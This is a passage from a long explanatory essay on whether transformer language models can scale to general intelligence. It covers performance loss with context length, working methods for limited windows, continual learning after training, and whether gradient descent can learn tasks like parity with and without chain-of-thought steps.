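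Experiments can partly separate these causes. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, inserting up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the information and the question. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy out the information and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent.

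Du and colleagues then blocked the model from attending to the irrelevant tokens at all. This left the same words as in the short problem, but with a large gap in their position numbers. When the task was to add up three of 50 listed variables, Llama's accuracy fell from 97 to 47 percent at a gap of 30,000. Crowding can't explain this, because no other tokens were competing for attention. Unfamiliar distances between tokens are a more likely cause.

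In another version, the researchers put blank spaces before the problem and kept the information next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent. Crowding is a plausible cause here, since the model could attend to the spaces.

These results may be weak evidence about today's best models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added up the variables perfectly with 30,000 spaces in between, and Gemini scored 6 points higher on school mathematics with the spaces than without them. The largest reported drop was 68 points, for Claude on general knowledge, which left it at about 15 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. The same table lists identical figures for Claude on adding variables and on coding, which looks like a copying error.

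*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty for models is finding the evidence. It adapts the test by Modarressi and colleagues to texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. This conclusion doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who deliberately made the evidence easy to find by keeping it in one piece at the start of the text. In ordinary use, the evidence is scattered and worded differently from the question, so searching for it probably causes more failures than length does by itself.

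Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy, in which the model first copies out the relevant information and then solves the problem in a fresh window that contains only that copy. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 irrelevant tokens, this raised the accuracy of the small model Mistral-7B from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It depends on the model copying the right information.

### Working with a limited window

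People manage long projects without keeping everything in mind. In the LessWrong dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, habryka and dxu discuss how the brain can pursue long-term goals even though it can do only limited computation in a short time. They suggest that general reasoning depends on recurrence, in which the results of earlier thinking feed into later thinking, rather than on a huge context window. If so, a modest window might be enough for a language model, as long as it contains the right material at each step.

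*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats the ways of doing this as rules for choosing which part of the accumulated text the model sees. Zhang and colleagues compared several of these methods using GPT-5. The table gives scores out of 100 on questions about computer code, questions that require combining information from several of 1,000 documents, and the two OOLONG tasks.

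| Method | Code | Documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive calls, one level deep | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive calls, three levels deep | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

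The documents contained between 6 and 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can accept, which explains the zero in the top row. Some of the code was also too long for the context window.

**Retrieval** means software searches a large collection and puts the most relevant passages into the window. The collection can be as large as a disk allows. But a passage that the search misses does not reach the model. A keyword search for "Dresden", for example, would not find the sentence about the opera house. Searching by meaning helps with such cases, but it doesn't suit questions that depend on nearly every line of a text.

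**Summarising** the history whenever the window is nearly full works well when a task has a few important results to carry forward, but the model writes each summary before it is clear which details later steps will need. A summary may record that a programmer changed a setting but leave out the reason, and a few hours later the model may change it back. On OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every entry matters, summaries brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues had a much smaller model write GPT-5's summaries to save money, so the reported scores may understate what the method can do.

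The model must also keep its goal in the summary or restate the goal before it drops out of the context window. Habryka noted that a model trained only to imitate people wouldn't learn to do this, since people have little reason to keep restating the problem as they write. He thought a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it.

**Files** let a model keep plans, results and source documents outside the window and reread them when needed. Unlike a summary, a file can preserve the original wording. But a file helps only if the model keeps track of it and opens it at the right time, and whatever the model reads takes up space in the window again. In the comparison, a coding assistant with the text in a file scored highest on documents and about the same as recursive calls on code, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

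**Recursive calls** let a model pass parts of the text to fresh copies of itself. In the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the software stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that inspects the text, splits it and calls a language model on each piece. The code stores the answers in further variables, and the main model receives only a short extract of anything the code prints. For OOLONG-Pairs, the calls can label the individual entries, and ordinary code can then go through the pairs.

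This doesn't have to be expensive. One level of recursive calls cost an average of 99 cents per question on the documents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that just feeding all the documents to the smaller GPT-5-mini would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75. A few runs cost much more than the rest because the model kept having trouble finding an answer.

A model that divides a text among recursive calls can't consider the whole text at once. If a clause on page 10 of a contract changes the meaning of one on page 400, the model will detect this only if some call receives both clauses or the call that processes page 10 reports the first one. The result therefore depends on how the main model divides the work. When GPT-5.2 used recursive calls on a test of long reasoning, its score rose from 37 to 93 percent on chess problems but fell from 26 to 6 percent on mathematics. With hints on how to break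 the problems down, it reached 32 percent in mathematics. Weaker models may also make errors in the code that divides the work, and deeper recursion can then spread those errors.

Training may reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters to make recursive calls on a task that involves counting and reproducing particular passages. The training texts had 64,000 tokens and two such passages, but the skill carried over to texts with a million tokens and eight passages.

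### When the history itself is the problem

Some difficulties on long tasks would remain even with an unlimited window. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models on long, multi-turn data analysis and finds that accuracy falls by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. The models do fairly well at setting up an analysis but struggle to revise it or return to an earlier version.

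*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested whether the length of the text caused such declines by limiting how much of the history a model could see. If it did, this should have helped, but performance got worse. The paper concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text. That conclusion may be too strong, because cutting the history can also remove information the model needs.

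Experiments that keep the length constant give a clearer result. In one, Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into a model's record. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes another, in which models played repeated games that tempt players to exploit each other. Replacing the visible history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length restored much of the models' cooperation. A model that removes its failed attempts from the window and keeps a short note of why they failed may therefore do better than one with room for everything.

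## Can a model go on learning after training?

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's main training has ended. A new accountant gets better at the job over several months, and much of what she learns is never written down. A language model given a complete record of those months would still have the same weights as on the first day. Ruthenis had this difference in mind when he replaced "long-term memory" with "long-term adaptation".

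### Months on the job

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel says he has spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his interview show, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips to post. He rates their work five out of ten, but is more bothered that it doesn't improve. His human editors became very good by noticing what the audience liked and thinking about it, whereas he can only rewrite a model's instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes, which would not enable a beginner to play Charlie Parker.

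Models do adapt within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs and improve once it has seen how he rewrote them. But the improvement is lost when the session ends. Summaries save only part of what the model picked up, and he reports that the coding assistant Claude Code often undid a hard-won optimisation as a result. He estimates that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

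Greenblatt replied that for most useful tasks, the main limit was something other than learning on the job. He wrote in mid-2025 that models couldn't match what a person could do in three hours of software engineering, usually because they got confused or managed the work badly. His reply is weaker now because models have become much better at long software tasks, and a model's failure to improve on the job matters more when it starts out more capable.

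*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this gap. It gives up to ten points for each of ten mental abilities, one of which is storing new long-term memories. The tests of storage include recalling the plot of a film from last weekend and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storage, although GPT-4 totalled 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 totalled 57. The project's website gives scores for only these two models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reuses the scores but also combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a zero for one ability reduces the result to almost nothing, however high the other scores are.

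Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a long context window only hides this weakness, and that it fails for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. But their test may not isolate the weakness very well. Chatbots can now save notes from one conversation and load them into the next, which is enough to recall a shopping list. A model that had learned nothing in Ruthenis's sense could therefore earn several points in a new round of scoring.

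### A textbook in the window

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model with fixed weights can't learn the way people do, no matter how much text it can take in. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, and people's brains change as they learn. To imitate that learning faithfully, the model would have to reproduce in its temporary activity what a learning algorithm achieves by changing weights millions of times.

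In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines a developer who removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Within a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many new ideas the model can stack on top of each other. The next pass starts over. A student with the same books would need weeks, but she would gradually come to understand them because her brain would change as she studied.

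Byrnes's main opponent in the discussion answered that once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation in its chain of thought, which its lower layers can use on later passes. The cached keys and values for that explanation would then do the same job as changed weights. Byrnes replied that such notes are only more textbook material, and textbooks already explain matrices. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. The opponent thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, and to try another when one didn't help, but conceded that current models are bad at this and that the training would be inefficient.

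Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment. Byrnes accepts that a model could follow the rules of a Turing machine without understanding them, so the proofs about chains of thought don't refute him. But his conclusion seems too strong for parts of linear algebra. Multiplying matrices consists of multiplying and adding ordinary numbers, which the model can already do, so it could work through many problems by spelling out each definition. It would have to spell them out again every time, and the reasoning needed for research that builds on dozens of such definitions might become hopelessly long. The dispute is then about how much text the model would have to write, like the dispute over how many words it takes to write down a wordless thought.

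Byrnes says that if software repeatedly collected new data and trained the model on it, the learning would come from that software and not from imitation. He leaves open whether such a system could work, so his argument counts much more against the strict reading of the scaling claim than against the broad one.

### Why not just keep training?

The obvious remedy is to train the model on whatever happens at work. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Let *L*_new be the penalty on the new material and *L*_old the penalty on everything the model could do before. One training step moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient of *L*_new, which changes the old penalty by about

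Δ*L*_old ≈ −η ∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the penalty on the old material goes up. Training doesn't correct this, because the old material is no longer in the data. The network usually has room for both the old and the new material. As *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) points out, a network that forgets one task while learning another can typically do well on both if it trains on them together.

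Developers can therefore mix old examples into the new training, a method called replay, at the price of going over old ground again and again. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, leaves out the old examples and makes important weights harder to move:

*L*(*w*) = *L*_new(*w*) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ* is the old value of a weight, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old abilities depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 billion extra numbers, two for each weight. *TFGN* (2026) argues that such methods take too many resources for large language models. It adds that they require information about where one task ends and the next begins, which ordinary use doesn't provide. Researchers can also edit single facts directly in the weights, but the paper reports that these edits start to interfere with each other after about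 a thousand.

Scarce examples are a separate problem. Pretraining may present an important fact in hundreds of different wordings, while a client mentions a preference once. Two-hop tests by Balesni and colleagues also suggest that a model may be less able to reason about an event after training on it than when given a note about it in the context window.

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and most work doesn't come with one. A clip may get few views because it was a bad choice, or because of the topic or the day. Patel can imagine a model that turns his comments into practice problems with checkable answers, but he thinks this would be very hard to build. Greenblatt thinks learning at work is already close to reinforcement learning, since people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. He thinks models are worse than people at learning a lot from each attempt and at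 judging their own work reliably. Their judgments have to stay reliable when they are used for training. If a model slightly overrates long answers and trains on its own ratings, its answers will get longer without getting better. Greenblatt considers both weaknesses matters of degree and says both are shrinking.

### How much experience people and models need

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads alone. That figure exaggerates the difference in how much practice each needed, because many of Waymo's miles come from a taxi service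 that already worked, and a learner driver has had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving. Waymo's system also isn't a language model.

The transformers in *Physics of Language Models* trained on a trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many as a person is estimated to encounter in 30 years, and could still barely combine two facts. The gap in computation is about as large. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and he expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. He argues that if a model could learn as efficiently as the best people with no more computation than a brain uses, the available computing power would make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. He therefore doubts that models need to learn that efficiently before they can automate AI research.

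These figures are all for learning that changes the weights. Within the context window, models often need about as few examples as a person would, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. This learning is fast but temporary, and a language model has no way to transfer it to the weights, where learning is slow but permanent. The essay compares the model to a patient with amnesia who can follow a conversation but remembers none of it the next morning.

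### Getting better at learning in context

One response is to rely on in-context learning, the fast kind, and improve it. A commenter in an online debate about scaling pointed out that models learn this ability during pretraining, which rewards it because a model that picks up an invented term on page 2 of a document predicts page 3 better. Inefficient training therefore doesn't limit how efficiently the trained model can learn. Animals, similarly, can learn much faster than the evolutionary process that produced them. In principle, a larger transformer of the same design could learn more from one unfamiliar paper than a person can, and then write the next paper in the same context window.

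The commenter admitted that in-context learning was still worse than ordinary training in most respects, and didn't think the superhuman version was very likely. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context window. The models lost much of the first language when they learned the second, even though no weights had changed, so forgetting can apparently happen inside the window too. The experiment also shows that models can learn something substantial from reference material, but it is an easier test than Byrnes's because learning a new language mostly means learning new names for familiar things.

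Developers could also train a model to write notes that help it later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding notes by how much they improve performance on later tasks, with a penalty for length, but its author hadn't tried it.

### Changing weights during use

Test-time training lets some of the weights change while the model is working. Titans, a design from Google Research, adds a small memory network to a transformer. For each piece of text, the model produces a key **k** and a value **v**, and the memory *M* has to output the value when it receives the key. Its error is

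ℓ = ‖*M*(**k**) − **v**‖²

A large error means the text was surprising, and the memory's weights then move further towards storing it:

*S*ₜ = η*S*ₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ  and  *M*ₜ = (1 − α)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The term *S* carries some of the surprise over to the text that follows, and α makes old contents fade. During the main training, the model learns to set η, θ and α for each piece of text, and so learns what to store and what to discard. The memory stays the same size however long the text gets.

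*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Titans, after being fine-tuned for a test that scatters the necessary facts across a million tokens, answered over 90 percent of the questions correctly. The largest version of Titans had 760 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The same researchers followed it with Hope, in which different blocks of weights change at different speeds. Fast blocks take in the current text, while slow ones change only after longer stretches, so they can gradually store lasting patterns. The researchers put such blocks into a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on a further 15 billion tokens. It was better at learning new categories one after another than models using in-context learning or several other continual learning methods. With three speeds, it also kept nearly all it had learned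 of one rare language after learning a second. But versions of Hope trained from scratch, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, did worse than ordinary transformers at finding a single fact in a text.

A commenter under *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* prefers a simpler approach called end-to-end test-time training. The model fine-tunes itself on the text it reads, and the main training optimizes its starting weights so that this fine-tuning works well.

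All these methods make a model harder to serve to many people. A data centre normally reads the weights from memory once and uses them for dozens of users at the same time. If each of 50 users had a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, the copies would take up 7,000 GB, compared with 140 GB for one shared copy. Changing only a small memory network takes much less memory. So does low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large matrix of weights unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 8,192 rows has about 67 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 16 have 262,144 in total, or 0.4 percent as many.

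Fine-tuning a LoRA for every new document would take time. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and outputs the small matrices that fine-tuning would have produced. A participant in the discussion with Byrnes cited it as evidence that models have no built-in disadvantage at continual learning. Byrnes said it didn't count as the "real" kind. Doc-to-LoRA does move information from the context window into the weights, but its second network will probably work best on documents like those it was trained on.

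Sparse memory layers deal with forgetting more directly. Such a layer contains a very large table of entries, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. When the model trains on new material, the procedure changes only the entries that this material uses heavily and other text rarely uses. The old and new gradients then involve different weights, so their product in the formula for forgetting is close to zero. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes new and old knowledge in continual learning as colliding, being kept apart or merging, and sparse memory keeps them apart. This suits facts but may suit skills less well, because a better sense of what makes a good clip ought to affect many of the model's judgements, and nobody can say in advance which entries those judgements depend on.

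In-context learning may also help a model learn through changes to its weights. Chan presented tests of the idea that a model can change its weights more selectively once it has inferred its task from the context, in a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference titled *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

### Learning from its own output

A model can also use the text in its context window to write training data for itself. Suppose it reads a company's manual and answers a thousand questions about it. A copy of the model then trains to give the same answers without the manual. If this works, the copy behaves as though the manual were in its window, which is free for something else. Training on many questions also makes up for the manual stating each rule only once. Another participant in the discussion with Byrnes suggested a similar loop, in which the model learns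 something in context, trains on the result and starts again from the improved weights, though he noted that forgetting would be a problem.

The method can't supply new observations. A model can work out many consequences of what a client has said, but it can't learn what the client thinks of the latest draft by generating more text. The model may also fill the data with its own mistakes, which training would then make permanent. The method works best where something independent can check the output, as a compiler does for code.

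New observations have to come from using the model. In a comment on Patel's essay, one of the people behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, described an inelegant way continual learning might arrive. Developers would add a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real jobs. Patel sees an enormous advantage in this, because copies of one model could work in every profession and pool what they learn. But much of what an employee learns is confidential or applies only to one employer. If two clients want opposite things, a model trained on both sets of records may suit neither.

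Companies already replace their models often. In *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an article on why new models keep appearing, Sullivan (2026) counts eight flagship releases from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in 2026 up to late September. Anthropic's releases came every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days after that. Many of the releases were cheaper or repackaged versions, and the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed. Frequent releases can keep a model's general knowledge up to date, but a new version contains no more information about a particular customer's business than the old one.

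Developers also prepare models for work by having them practise on simulated web browsers and spreadsheets. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) takes this as a sign that AGI is not close. If models would soon be able to learn on the job, the practice would be a waste of money, since people don't rehearse every program they might need. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected the problem to be solved in two years would still want a product to sell in the meantime.

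### Three conditions for a dead end

The commenter who described in-context learning as a learned ability also set out what it would take for transformers to be stuck. Three things would have to be true together:

- In-context learning stops improving before it can do even a little useful work on new topics.
- Training stays so inefficient that new or rare topics never have enough data.
- Nobody finds a way to generate synthetic data that is both plentiful and useful.

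On this view, models could reach general intelligence if any one of the three premises fails. Good synthetic data would make up for inefficient training. A model that inferred a thousand further claims for every statement it found on a rare topic might close the gap with people. Very strong in-context learning would let a model do the research needed to fix its own remaining faults. More efficient training would need less data, and the commenter thought reinforcement learning had shown human-level efficiency in increasingly realistic settings, though the systems involved were no longer just transformers.

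The other side in the debate objected that transformers can't produce useful data about unfamiliar things. This objection points to a weakness in the list, because its three conditions are closely connected. If someone gave each condition a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all three holding would be only 34 percent. But a model that is poor at learning in context will also write poor training data about new topics, so the true figure could be much closer to 70 percent. The list also leaves out forgetting and the lack of a clear reward. Plentiful data would not help much if every round of training on it damaged something else the model had learned, unless developers could afford to retrain on everything.

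Even so, the argument leaves sceptics with more to prove than they may realise. They have to explain why every workaround will fail, not just show that weights stay fixed today or that training is inefficient.

### What the laboratories ship

The memory that companies sell consists mostly of text. ChatGPT and Claude summarise past conversations into a profile loaded into the next one, and coding assistants read files of instructions at the start of each session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written in 2026, says that no leading model could yet store experience in its weights, though Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean had mentioned that future Gemini models might incorporate Titans. Its author expects weight updates to be used first where developers can compute them offline and share them among many users. The author is most interested in a more distant possibility, that businesses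 would pay for a model whose weights are regularly updated on their own code, documents and messages.

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suspects that practicality and economics hold back continual learning more than any technical barrier does, and that companies would pursue it harder if their current approach started to work less well. Safety may be another reason for delay. Chan warns that many methods for testing and aligning AI systems assume a single model that doesn't change. A company that tests a model before release can't be sure the results still apply after the model has spent a month learning from customers.

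Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that some lab would release a product called continual learning in 2026. He thought it would be real progress, much as GPT-3 was for in-context learning, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Ruthenis was more pessimistic in *A Bear Case*. He expected further progress but thought no known approach would be enough for AGI.

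In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. The AI 2027 author gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expects AI to automate AI research first and then solve the problem of learning after training. His earlier date depends on models being able to do research without learning on the job. Byrnes's opponent and Greenblatt both think this is plausible, since models already know so much of the field from training. If research instead has to be learned through practice, like the saxophone in Patel's example, AI can't reach the earlier date by this route.

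## Can training find the right weights?

Some setting of a transformer's weights can run any computer program, but training has to reach a suitable setting from a random start. Researchers use the term learnability for whether training can do this with a realistic amount of data and computing power. Ruthenis gave current training about a 30 percent chance of finding the algorithm of human intelligence.

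Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. This works well if slightly better weights earn a slightly lower penalty, but not if the penalty is the same everywhere except very close to the only good setting, because there is then no slope to follow.

### A hidden set of bits

The parity problem is the standard example of such a gap. Each input consists of 30 random bits. Someone has secretly chosen 15 of the 30 positions, and the answer is whether the bits in those positions add up to an odd or even number. The model trains on many inputs with their correct answers and must then answer for new inputs. There are 155,117,520 ways to choose the 15 positions.

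A nearly correct guess about the positions is worth nothing. A model that had found 14 of the 15 would still be right only half the time, because the missing bit is as likely to change the answer as not. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain what this does to training. Suppose there are *N* possible hidden sets and *F* limits the typical size of the model's gradient. The part of the training signal that depends on which set is correct then has a variance of at most

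*F*² / *N*

With 155 million sets, that part of the signal is typically at most 1/12,000 of *F*. With 32 hidden positions among 64 bits, it is less than a billionth of *F*, which is smaller than the rounding error in the number formats that networks commonly use.

A few dozen examples would usually be enough to identify the right set, because each answer can rule out about half of the sets that remain. Gaussian elimination, a textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can find it quickly by comparing examples with one another. Gradient descent instead averages a signal over the examples, and here that average is close to useless.

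In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model from 2018, on a 32-bit version of the parity problem. It had learned nothing after more than two million steps. They note that the theoretical limit applies to full gradient descent, which uses exact averages. Training on small random batches can learn parity if the weights start from a specially constructed setting, but developers normally start from random weights.

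### Supplying the steps

The problem becomes easy if the training examples also give the running result after each hidden bit. If the first four hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running results are odd, odd, even and odd. Each result depends only on the previous result and one more bit. By the last of the 15 steps, the model has 30 input bits and 14 earlier results to choose from, which makes 946 possible pairs. It therefore makes 15 choices, each among at most 946 pairs, instead of one choice among 155 million sets.

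The right pair also stands out clearly. To test a pair, we can write even values as +1 and odd values as −1, multiply together the two candidates and the result they should predict, and add up these products over 10,000 examples. The right pair gives a total of 10,000, because every product is 1. For a wrong pair, the products mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 100, positive or negative.

Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity from this signal in a single update of its weights. Their version combines the hidden bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. During training, the model receives the correct earlier results whenever it predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. Pretraining on text works the same way, since the model predicts each token from the writer's preceding text. The proof makes the task easier than it would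 be for a real model, because one part of the network is set in advance to combine two bits, so the model only has to learn which bits to combine.

In an experiment by Kim and Suzuki with 32 hidden positions among 64 bits, a model trained only on final answers never did better than guessing. A model trained with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier results at each step, solved the problem. A third model was scored on every intermediate result but had to build on its own earlier results, and it failed because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. It succeeded when Kim and Suzuki added a check that switched off each later stage until the stage before it produced something informative.

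The same approach works far beyond parity. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network can learn any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, if the training data breaks the problem into enough small steps. Without the steps, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can learn some of these problems, because an efficient method that could always work out a program from its inputs and outputs could also break codes that people consider secure.

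*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) extends the positive result to linear models, which are much simpler than transformers. Malach also used worked examples to teach four-digit multiplication to a network with 775 million parameters and no attention. It did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had trained for arithmetic. For problems of this kind, good worked examples seem to matter more than the design of the network.

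*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of examples needed can be independent of the chain's length if the same rule produces every token. A language model meets this condition because it uses the same weights for every token. But training still requires worked examples, and Malach acknowledges that supplying long records of a computation is often impractical. Textbooks contain many worked solutions, but a doctor's notes may record a diagnosis and leave out most of the thinking that led to it.

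### The globality barrier

Parity is an artificial problem, but *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that could help identify other tasks with the same difficulty. This measure, the globality degree, is the smallest number of input tokens that together reveal something useful about the answer when it is already known how often each token occurs in the input. The parity of 15 hidden bits has a degree of 15, because any 14 of them reveal nothing about the answer. Writing out the running results reduces the degree of each step to 2.

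Abbe and colleagues' main example is a list of links between points. The links form either one large loop of 2*n* points or two separate loops of *n* points each, and the model has to decide whether two given points are connected. A person could solve this by following the links from one point. But any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least *n*. When they trained small models in the style of GPT-2, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with *n*. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps when each small loop had seven or more points. Models learned it easily when the training examples spelled out the path from the first point.

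Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer. So far, they have proved that training fails on one variant of the loop task. They also prove that letting the model write before it answers doesn't help with this variant if training scores only the answer, and so doesn't guide the model towards useful steps.

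These results concern networks that start with random weights. A pretrained language model has already trained on text in which people follow routes, count and carry digits, and it may be able to break down a new problem using steps it learned elsewhere. The barrier is therefore less worrying for reasoning that people often write out than for kinds of thinking they rarely put into text.

### Problems longer than the training examples

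A model may learn the steps in its training examples without learning to continue past the length of those examples. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to write out paths of six links in their loop task. It soon did this perfectly but failed on paths of twelve, apparently because it had learned how long a path should be along with how to follow one.

Letting the model see only the question and its latest result at each step reduced this problem, because the model had to learn a rule for getting from one result to the next. A model trained this way on parity problems of up to 30 bits could solve problems of up to 50 or 55 bits. A model trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 18 digits.

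Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* when a simple transformer will solve problems longer than those it was trained on. They study tasks where a series of moves changes something's state, and the model writes down each new state. One example is tracking a dial with six positions. For any two positions, exactly one of the six possible turns takes the dial from the first to the second. A model trained on short problems of this type can solve much longer ones, up to a length of *d*^*c*, where *d* is the maximum length in their setting and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

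Following one cup while five cups change places is harder than the dial task. Of the 120 ways to rearrange five cups, 24 move the cup from position 1 to position 3. On tasks like this, the model's range extends only to a fixed multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which focuses sharply on the relevant information in the dial task but is partly diverted by distractors in the cup task.

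Once the model can solve problems twice as long as those it trained on, it can write out solutions to them, train on these solutions and again double the length it can solve. Eight doublings would take it from 4 moves to 1,024. Huang and colleagues prove that this works for a one-layer transformer in their artificial setting, and their experiments show the same result. Outside such a setting, a model may not solve the longer problems reliably enough to produce good training data, and it would then train on its own wrong solutions.

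### Does predicting the next token prevent planning?

Some critics object to the training objective. Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, argued that language models cannot plan over long periods because they are trained to predict the next token. He argued that this objective is short-sighted and that the model can do only a fixed amount of computation per token, which makes deliberation over many tokens almost impossible.

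A commenter called hmys pointed out that training also shapes a model's internal vectors. Later positions draw on what the network computed at earlier ones, so if the model makes a bad prediction 100 tokens later, training adjusts the earlier computation too. Training therefore favors early computation that helps predict text far ahead. Wyeth agreed that this undermined an important part of his argument, and concluded that models could think about a text in greater depth as it got longer.

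Another commenter, williawa, replied that this conclusion went too far. Information has to move up a layer whenever it moves to a later position, so a longer text doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent computations unless the model writes something down and reads it back. Wyeth agreed and said he had "updated too far", but he still considered his original claim wrong because models can reuse their earlier thinking.

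The remaining part of his argument is a doubt about whether models learn to write text that helps them reason. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting words, whether or not those words would help it reason, so it learns to write useful intermediate steps only to the extent that people wrote such steps in the training text. Reinforcement learning addresses this directly by making the model more likely to write text that leads to a correct answer. In early 2025, Wyeth doubted that reinforcement learning would work well beyond a narrow class of tasks.

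### Finding steps that nobody wrote down

In GRPO and similar reinforcement learning methods, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the score for attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here *R*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt out of eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training makes the successful chain of thought more probable. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would learn from only about one problem in 125,000, with eight attempts at each.

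*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tests this two-stage training on the parity of 50 bits. The training data mixed short examples with long ones that showed the steps. When the long examples were scarce, next-token prediction alone produced models that couldn't solve new problems. The same models succeeded after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

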